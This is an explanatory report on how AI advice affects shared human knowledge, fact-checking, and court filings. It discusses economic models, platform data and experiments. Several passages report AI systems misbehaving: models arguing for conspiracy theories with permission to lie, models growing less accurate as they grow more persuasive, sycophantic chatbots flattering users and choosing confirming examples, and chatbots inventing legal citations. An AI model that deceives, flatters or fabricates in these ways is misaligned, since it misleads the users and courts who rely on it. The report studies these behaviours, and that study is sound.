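When people work on their own problems, they also produce knowledge that helps others. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient but also a little about the disease, and later doctors benefit. Nobody pays for this benefit, so people decide how hard to work by considering only their own case. AI advice on that case replaces some of their effort, so they also produce less knowledge for others.

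An answer counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. An estimate of precision *x* is right with probability *G*(*x*) = 2Φ(√*x*) − 1, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. So *G*(1) is 68% and *G*(4) is 95%. The slope of *G*, written *g*, measures how much a little extra precision raises this probability, and it falls as precision rises.

In a simple version, people earn 1 if both answers are right and nothing otherwise, effort costs *e*²/2, and the other constants in the effort condition equal 1. Each person then chooses the effort at which

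*G*(*X*) · *g*(1 + *e* + *τ*) = *e*

The left side is the gain from slightly more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort. The 1 in the brackets represents what people know about their own case at the start. People make more effort when there is more shared knowledge, because a good personal answer is then more likely to be useful. They make less effort when AI is more accurate, because extra precision adds little to an answer that is already good.

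Shared knowledge in the next period is

*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + *k* · *e*))

Here *k* is how much each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and it is larger when more people pool what they learn. Σ² is how fast the world changes. New diseases and treatments make old knowledge less useful, so a community that stops learning gradually knows less.

### One period and the long run

Suppose *X* = 1, *k* = 10 and Σ² = 0.5. Without AI, people choose an effort of about 0.144, the product of *G*(1) = 0.683 and *g*(1.144) = 0.211. Then *X* + *k* · *e* is 2.44, and *X* rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.41), or about 1.10. With an AI of accuracy *τ* = 2, effort drops to about 0.034, *X* + *k* · *e* is 1.34, and *X* falls to about 0.80.

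The AI raises its users' chance of a good personal answer from 72% to 92%, and their chance of getting both answers right from 49% to 63%. But the next group starts with less shared knowledge. Repeating the calculation until *X* stops changing gives the long-run results.

| AI accuracy (*τ*) | Effort | Shared knowledge (*X*) | General answer right | Personal answer right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
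| 0 (no AI) | 0.150 | 1.14 | 71% | 72% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.85 | 64% | 85% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.63 | 57% | 92% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.45 | 50% | 95% | 48% |

With *τ* = 2, people end up with little more than half the shared knowledge they would have had without AI. They still do slightly better overall, but most of the early gain has disappeared. With *τ* = 3, they are worse off than without AI. The best level of accuracy for these invented numbers is around 1.

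Acemoglu shared a Nobel prize in 2024 for other work, and the paper spread quickly online. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that popular summaries claimed Acemoglu's paper had proved that AI will destroy human knowledge and that more accurate AI is always worse. Neither claim is true even in this small example.

### When knowledge vanishes

In the example, shared knowledge settles at a lower level, but it can vanish if people's effort responds very strongly to its reward. In the full model, an effort of *e* costs *e*^α/α. The example uses α = 2, so people halve their effort when the reward for it halves. At α = 1.25, they would cut it to a sixteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, unless the AI is perfectly accurate, shared knowledge can collapse to zero only if α is below 1.25.

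This is because a small stock of knowledge needs very little upkeep. If *X* falls to a hundredth of an already low level, one ten-thousandth of the effort is enough to maintain it. With α = 2, people cut their effort only to a tenth, so knowledge recovers. With α = 1.2, they cut it to one hundred-thousandth, which is too little, so the remaining knowledge gradually disappears.

Even then, knowledge survives if the AI is only moderately accurate and the community starts with enough knowledge. Below a tipping point, a drop in knowledge reduces people's effort, which reduces knowledge further. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, knowledge falls to zero no matter how much the community starts with, and people don't know enough to use the AI's excellent advice.

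Nobody has measured α, which is how sharply people reduce their own effort as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi call it the linchpin of the argument and expect it to vary between fields. Doctors and lawyers must keep learning if they want to keep their licences and avoid being sued, while people in unsupervised work may drop the effort quickly. The trials with students and programmers show that people do less of the work themselves when AI can do it, but not how much further they would cut back as the AI improved. Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring α at firms that introduce AI to different teams at different times, by counting each team's contributions to public documentation and shared code.

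### Pooling knowledge or limiting accuracy

Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the model. In the example with *τ* = 2, doubling *k* to 20 raises long-run shared knowledge from 0.63 to 0.86 and the chance of getting both answers right from 53% to 59%. Pooling would have to become about four times as effective to restore shared knowledge to its level without AI.

This remedy has strong diminishing returns. When pooling is already very good, the AI accuracy a community can tolerate before collapse rises only with the logarithm of *k*. With α = 1.2, raising the tolerable accuracy by 1 would take roughly twelve times as much pooling.

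The other remedy is to deliberately make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a temporary moratorium to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

This would be very hard to do. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to degrade its own product, and that a country leading in AI has little reason to agree to a cap. Today's patients would also have to accept worse advice so that later ones benefit. The idea has some basis, since recruiters with a deliberately imperfect AI read résumés more carefully than those with a better one. But the mathematics tutor in the Turkish school kept students working by giving hints instead of answers, which seems a better way to preserve effort than giving people wrong advice.

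### What if users misjudge the AI?

The model assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and give its advice the right weight, so they can be unlucky but never trust it too much. It therefore leaves out the problem of judging AI, even though people in experiments badly overestimated ChatGPT.

Suppose instead that people in the example believe *τ* is 2 when it is really 0.5. They still cut their effort to 0.034 and expect to get the personal answer right 92% of the time, but they get it right only about 69% of the time, which is worse than the 72% they would manage without AI. If they had known the true accuracy, they would have worked harder, relied on the AI less and been right 79% of the time. So overtrusting AI can make people's own answers worse immediately, and it also reduces the knowledge they pass on.

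*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who have to learn how good an AI is. At each step they solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. Checking shows them whether the answer was right, while accepting it leaves them with a vaguer and overly favourable impression. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people checked 29% of the time when they were not influenced by others' habits. This fell to 0.2% when seeing others accept answers unchecked made people much more inclined to do the same.

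In a version of the model with weaker social influence, people checked 4% of the time, and cutting the cost of checking by three-quarters raised this only to 12%. Letting people see others check raised it to nearly 100%. But Biswas assumed that seeing others check is over three times as persuasive as seeing them not check, and with a weaker effect, checking recovered only partly. The simulation is more useful for showing that checking may decline gradually, without a sudden drop that anyone would notice.

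*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents another model, in which people estimate the risk of a serious AI failure from how often one has happened. Each period without a failure lowers their estimate. If they give the latest period a weight of 10%, ten such periods in a row cut the risk they perceive by about 65%. Meanwhile, they rely on AI more and lose the skill to catch its errors, so the real risk rises. Meng also treats the ability to check AI as a public good, because someone who keeps it protects other people too. People who consider only their own benefit therefore practise checking too little.

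Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system might not grow complacent. They might take the lack of failures as a sign that everyone was relying on AI more. It seems a lot to expect ordinary users to reason this way, but regulators could.

### Older experts and new discoveries

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problem. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap. Older experts often spend their time teaching and correcting others, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do so. A steady supply of knowledge from such people would keep *X* from ever settling at zero.

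The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but AI systems now prove theorems. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. They add that AI could make people's own effort more productive, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In one extension of their model, AI produces "synthetic data", meaning knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort, as when a program checks its own proofs. Shared knowledge then no longer collapses to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. In another, better AI also improves pooling, and the main result still holds unless pooling improves very fast.

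Robbins notes that the older experts would enter the equations in the same way as synthetic data, so one calculation covers both. In the example with *τ* = 2, restoring shared knowledge to 1.14 would take an outside supply about three-quarters as large as what people's own learning used to add. AI might well supply that much in mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but this is less likely in fields where testing an idea takes years.

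Experts could also supply much of it, but today's experts learned their work before AI. If juniors now learn less, fewer experts will be able to supply it in thirty years. Automated plants had a similar problem, because the first ones relied on skills that later operators never acquired.

Counting AI's discoveries as shared knowledge has another problem. In the model, each new group inherits everything the community knows without studying it. Real people have to learn what is in the textbooks, and a discovery nobody has learned doesn't help anyone notice that a chatbot is wrong.

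### One AI for everyone

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also worked on a model of how AI spreads beliefs. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each person starts with one clue about the truth and repeatedly averages their belief with the beliefs of people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Members of a large group listen mostly to one another, so their early mistakes count for too much even without the AI. An AI that retrains quickly picks up those mistakes and repeats them to everyone.

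If the AI in the model updates too fast, no range of ways to weight its training data reliably makes people's beliefs more accurate than having no AI. Using several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, does reliably help, and replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. People who all got a false belief from the same AI can't independently check one another, so the error is harder to catch.

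Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model individual minds instead in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Their equations track people's ability to reason about new problems and the knowledge they build up by reasoning. AI can strengthen or weaken both. If AI weakens the link between ability and knowledge enough, the stable level of ability disappears. The researchers call irreversible decline a hypothesis and say that existing studies have not shown a lasting loss.

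Each of these models shows what would follow if AI discouraged learning or checking, or repeated people's mistakes back to them, but none measures how strongly AI has any of these effects. Counting them as several independent warnings would therefore be a mistake.

### Are people sharing less?

It is easier to test whether people share less knowledge in public once AI can answer them in private. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, received only 1,442 new questions in July 2026, about 99% fewer than at its peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI can't explain the whole fall, since Poleg shows in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that questions peaked long before generative AI arrived. But a study cited by Kallel and El Louadi found that activity on the site fell by about a quarter relative to comparable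 platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

Most of the questions that disappeared were easy. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI to classify 54,600 Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, and novel questions grew to 41% of all posts within seven months.

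Another easy question on a popular topic probably adds little to what programmers know, so shared knowledge may have shrunk much less than the number of questions. But programmers were probably asking fewer advanced questions too. The share of advanced questions rose about three and a half times, while the total number of questions on the site fell by 81.5% between December 2024 and December 2025 alone. The site's old answers are still there, but they will go out of date as software changes.

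Reddit, a large discussion site, shows a different pattern. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide a loss as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

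Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones. Different kinds of community had already been diverging. This is good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, including those for Stack Overflow. However, the six-month result covers a time when chatbots were much worse and far fewer people used them.

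The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker than Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. They claim that people read and write fewer articles where ChatGPT is a good substitute, citing *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote. The study found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to others, but it describes the apparent fall in edits as inconclusive.

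Later work is also mostly about readers. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight drop in views of some science topics in 2024 but could not link it to AI. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate that Google's AI summaries cut Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. Losing readers may eventually leave Wikipedia with fewer editors. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research that found only small effects on editing so far, along with a growing share of AI-written text in new articles.

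A fall in public questions also doesn't prove that people are learning less. Kallel and El Louadi note that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on company sites. Others can't read those conversations, so less knowledge would still be pooled, but better sharing could fix that more easily than it could fix a loss of effort.

In the model's original equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed while people lose the general knowledge they need to use its advice. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse as shared knowledge shrinks, but the equations don't include that effect, so years of improving AI would not refute the model. A better test would follow people in a field where AI use is heavy and check whether their general knowledge declines and their decisions get worse even though the AI's advice does not.

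## Chatbots that help people check claims

A chatbot can give people some of the knowledge they need to check a claim and save them some of the time it takes. Someone who suspects that an election was rigged can ask a chatbot for the evidence. Unlike a reader of a newspaper's fact-check, they can then explain what still looks suspicious and get an answer on that point.

The strongest case that AI could improve public judgement comes from chatbots that help people check claims. Short conversations with a chatbot have lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. There is much less evidence that people then judge new claims better on their own, and chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods.

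### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a sentence, and people rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, answering the person's own evidence, which took about eight minutes on average. A comparison group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

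In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, about a fifth of its starting level. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, belief had not significantly recovered. However, most people still leaned towards their theory after the conversation. Only 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

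These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the published data, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. That September, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks sound.

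*Just the facts* examined why the conversations work by giving 1,297 people different versions. The AI still lowered belief when it told people it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without trying to persuade. It failed only when it had to persuade people without giving counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is a human. People therefore seem to respond to the evidence, not just to a machine's authority.

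In the 2024 experiments, though, people who trusted AI and institutions more changed their minds more. In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Americans used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to give higher credibility ratings. The people who could learn the most from a chatbot may be the least likely to believe it or to ask it anything.

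### Checking posts and headlines

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) notes that people increasingly ask chatbots whether headlines and viral pictures are genuine. In 2025 the social network X also began letting AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under a post once people who usually disagree with each other have rated them helpful.

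AI checkers agree fairly well with professional fact-checkers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search rate the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of these claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The two mostly ranked claims in a similar order, but they could still disagree about whether a particular claim was true.

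Rani and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 55 news pictures with headlines, some real and some made by AI. It classified 49 (89%) correctly, relying heavily on web search. In a small pilot, the same model classified everything correctly with both the picture and a search, but only 43% with the picture alone. This reliance on search could be a problem for new false stories, because a chatbot can also find the unreliable sites that misled people in the search-engine experiments.

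When most posts are true, a checker with 89% accuracy can still give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose people ask about 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false, and the checker judges 89% of each kind correctly. It would flag 89 of the false posts and 99 of the true ones. Human raters, like those who vote on Community Notes, could remove many of these false warnings, but only if they can recognise them.

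### Judging better with AI and without it

A person who identifies a fake picture with a chatbot's help may be no better at judging the next picture without it. Most debunking experiments measure belief in the claim the AI has just argued about, so they can't show whether people have learned to judge claims themselves.

Rani and colleagues studied 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged alone whether four news items were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer. They then judged new items alone. Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy on it by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fake ones.

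The paper offers only weak evidence for its suggestion that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. No group did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder pictures could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by about 7 points over the four weeks, with a plausible range from a fall of 15 to a rise of 2. This range makes a large improvement unlikely but doesn't establish a loss.

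These participants also never saw the AI give a wrong verdict, because the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged. The study therefore measured how well people judge news, but not how well they judge the AI.

Other results are more hopeful. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some people who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI, while others read a fact sheet or talked to the AI about something irrelevant. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, those who had discussed the first with the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second. In the 2024 experiments, too, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by 3 points after the conversation.

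This suggests that the effect went beyond correcting one claim. But those 15 theories were all false, so someone who had become more doubtful about everything would do as well as someone who had learned to tell true from false. The study of news pictures included real news, so it could distinguish the two, and it found no improvement.

The way a chatbot talks to people may affect how well they later detect fakes without it. Rani and colleagues found that people tended to detect more fakes on their own after conversations in which the AI had asked guiding questions, although they tended to be slightly less accurate while they had the AI's help. This resembles the result for AI tutors that give hints. However, the analysis was exploratory and covered many conversational styles, so some of the links it found could easily be due to chance.

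### Conclusions without reasons

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) proposes the term "belief offloading" for leaving the work of forming and maintaining beliefs to an AI. The term applies only when a person adopts a belief because of what the AI wrote, reasons or acts on it, and keeps holding it afterwards. Saving a phone number is ordinary cognitive offloading because it doesn't commit the person to a view, whereas a belief about immigration or vaccines affects how a person votes and acts, and which other claims they find plausible.

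The main danger to judgement is that people adopt the AI's conclusion without its reasons. They may well be right, but they won't know which new facts should change their minds. Guingrich and colleagues also point out that most users talk to only a few models, so a change to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. It is still unknown whether successful debunking works this way. People probably took in some of the evidence, since conversations without evidence had no effect. But a belief rating two months later doesn't show whether they still remembered any of it. Researchers could find out by asking participants to explain why the theory is wrong.

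### Arguing for falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told AI models to argue either for or against it, with permission to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People who heard the case for the theory found the AI more informative and trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against it.

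People's own judgement evidently gave them little protection, but instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A later correction also reversed the effect. So users depend heavily on the choices of whoever runs the chatbot and, if those choices are bad, on being corrected later.

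An AI can mislead people even when nobody tells it to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Several methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
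|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (for a 2025 version of GPT-4o) |
| Using that version of GPT-4o instead of a 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that another model expects to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the model on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The first row shows that when GPT-4o was asked for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. This is the most troubling row because asking for facts sounds like a safeguard.

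The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made, and accuracy tended to fall as the number rose. The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. At two minutes per claim, checking all 22 would take about 45 minutes, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

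These models were instructed to persuade, unlike a chatbot answering an ordinary question. Across all conditions, 81% of their claims were accurate. But an AI can be both persuasive and accurate. The debunking AI of 2024 was also meant to persuade, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims checked as true.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Sycophancy is a serious flaw in a chatbot used to check claims, because people often check claims they already half believe.

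Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects learning. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. People told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were. The chatbot then showed them another sequence that followed the true rule, and they guessed again.

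| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to flatter the person | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to fit their guesses. Its choice of examples seems to have done more harm than praise did, since people who used the flattering version did no worse.

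Even a perfectly logical user would fall into this trap. Suppose a user thinks two rules are equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up in twos", and all the numbers lie between 2 and 20. There are 720 sequences of three different even numbers, but only eight go up in twos. If the chatbot shows 8, 10, 12, and the user assumes it picked the example at random from those the true rule allows, the narrower rule becomes 90 times as likely as the other. The user's confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 99%. But if the chatbot chose the example to match the user's guess, the example is no evidence for either rule.

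When someone asks a chatbot for evidence that a medicine works, it may list only favourable studies. The user will then end up too confident, even if every study is real. Users should get a fairer sample if they ask for the strongest evidence on both sides without revealing which answer they hope for.

Users can also get some chatbots to affirm a false claim by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which people or scripts kept repeating a false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model.

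But someone who picks a chatbot to check claims because it seems fair could end up with the one that agrees with them. According to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and ones that disagreed with them as highly biased.

Sycophancy doesn't always entrench people's views. Human Progress describes an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered them and favoured their initial leanings, but its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average. Most experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. The advice may have had this effect because even a flattering answer can include considerations the person had not thought of.

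### What a second opinion is worth

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. This helps most when the two make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

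Newer models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference.

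Suppose two models each get 80 of 1,000 two-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will also miss about 6 of the 80 questions the first misses (8%). If they err together 7.7 times as often, it will miss about 49 of them.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 846 | 889 |
| Only the first wrong | 74 | 31 |
| Only the second wrong | 74 | 31 |
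| Both wrong | 6 | 49 |
| Error rate when the two agree | 0.8% | 5.3% |

When the two models agree, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 8% to under 1% if their errors are independent, but only to about 5% if they share errors. In the formula for errors that get through, the second opinion's *d* is 92% in the first case and 38% in the second. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the first model is then wrong about half the time, but the user has to find out which model is right.

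Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a physics problem for which four models all gave the answer 2,500 revolutions, when the correct answer was 3,536. All four had made the same faulty assumption, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

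Models that are very different from each other share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no link between the mistakes of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so most of their disagreements with a leading model's answer would be false alarms.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that models tend to conform to answers they see, so the second chatbot should give a more independent opinion if the user asks it the original question without pasting in the first one's answer.

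These results weaken Clark's hope that people can keep control by managing their tools well, because asking a second system is one of the easiest ways to check the first. The hope is more realistic when people use a check other than a second chatbot. Looking up a court's own record or running a program can expose a mistake that every chatbot makes.

### When the claim is about AI

Chatbots are bad at checking claims about how good chatbots are. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and compared the grades with the correct ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new rival is better may get an answer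 that seems reliable but contains both kinds of error.

A chatbot can be more useful for explaining what a claim means than for deciding whether it is true. If a company announces that its model can do a day's work, a reader can ask the chatbot how often the model has to succeed for that to count, who chose the tasks and who graded the results. The reader can then look for the answers in the original report and use lateral reading to see what people outside the company have written about it. A reader who checked METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete, for example, would find that they are based on the model succeeding half the time.

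Some claims about AI are easy to test directly. An accountant who reads that a chatbot is reliable on tax can check a sample of its answers against files they have already settled.

Most readers can't do this for a subject they don't know, and nobody can do it for an unreleased model. Asking several chatbots doesn't help with claims about a company's private tests either, because none of them has access to the results. Only people with access to the model or the data can check those claims, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust them.

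## How courts, mathematicians and outside evaluators check AI

Courts, mathematicians and outside evaluators check AI's work for people who can't check it themselves. They differ in how much time and money a check takes and in who is harmed when they miss an error.

| | Who checks | What a check takes | Who pays for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges | Seconds to look up a case, longer to read it | Clients, opponents and taxpayers |
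| Mathematics | Programs check the steps, people check the statement | Hours of computing and some expert time | Mathematicians who build on the result |
| Outside evaluators | A few specialist organisations | Skilled staff, and access that the company controls | Possibly the public |

### Invented court cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these decisions. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made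 them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Lawyers have kept making this mistake, even though newspapers around the world covered that case and looking up a citation is easy. By 23 November 2026 Charlotin had found 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About 60% of them date from 2026.

The number of cases did fall during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. Part of the fall may not be real, because he finds some cases late. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of those date from that period. He will probably find more cases from the autumn.

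Newer models also may not invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the citations. About 25% were fake in early versions, 1.2% in a version from August 2024 and 6.6% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation is equally likely to be fake, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the August 2024 rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The experiment doesn't cover the models of 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about those.

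Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is fair if we compare the database's 2,334 cases with the number of documents courts receive. But the database mostly covers cases in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material, so, like news reports of drivers misled by GPS, it can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

### Who files them and who catches them

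Most of the people caught had no lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn counted 160 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the law firms involved had a single lawyer, and another 40% had 2 to 25. Small firms are common, so this doesn't prove their lawyers are more careless, but they do have fewer colleagues who might catch a mistake. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the database included more than 800 cases involving lawyers by November 2026.

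In court, unlike in most uses of AI, an opponent gains by finding the error. The airline's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases cited in *Mata*. Judges sometimes reward this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In a Delaware case, the court found the false citations itself and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

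Penalties have grown since *Mata*, but they don't seem to have deterred people much. Someone who files one document in a lifetime is unlikely to have heard of the penalties. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes proposed rules in California and Texas that would make the duty to verify citations explicit. Lawyers already have to make sure their filings are accurate, so these rules may work mainly as reminders.

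Someone who skips the check also shifts work onto other people. The opponent has to search for a case that doesn't exist, which takes longer than finding one that does, and the judge may have to hold a hearing about it. AI adds to this burden by making documents easier to produce. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study of US federal courts in which early-case filings and other docket entries from plaintiffs without lawyers were 158% above the average from before AI. Many of these plaintiffs may have good claims that they could never have afforded to bring, but somebody still has to read what they file.

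### When the judge relies on a fake case

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that judges in many American state courts ask the lawyer for one side to draft an order and then sign it. An invented case in the draft can become part of the ruling. A Georgia trial court's order refusing to reopen a woman's divorce relied on two fictitious cases. She pointed this out on appeal, and Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, sent the case back for a new hearing.

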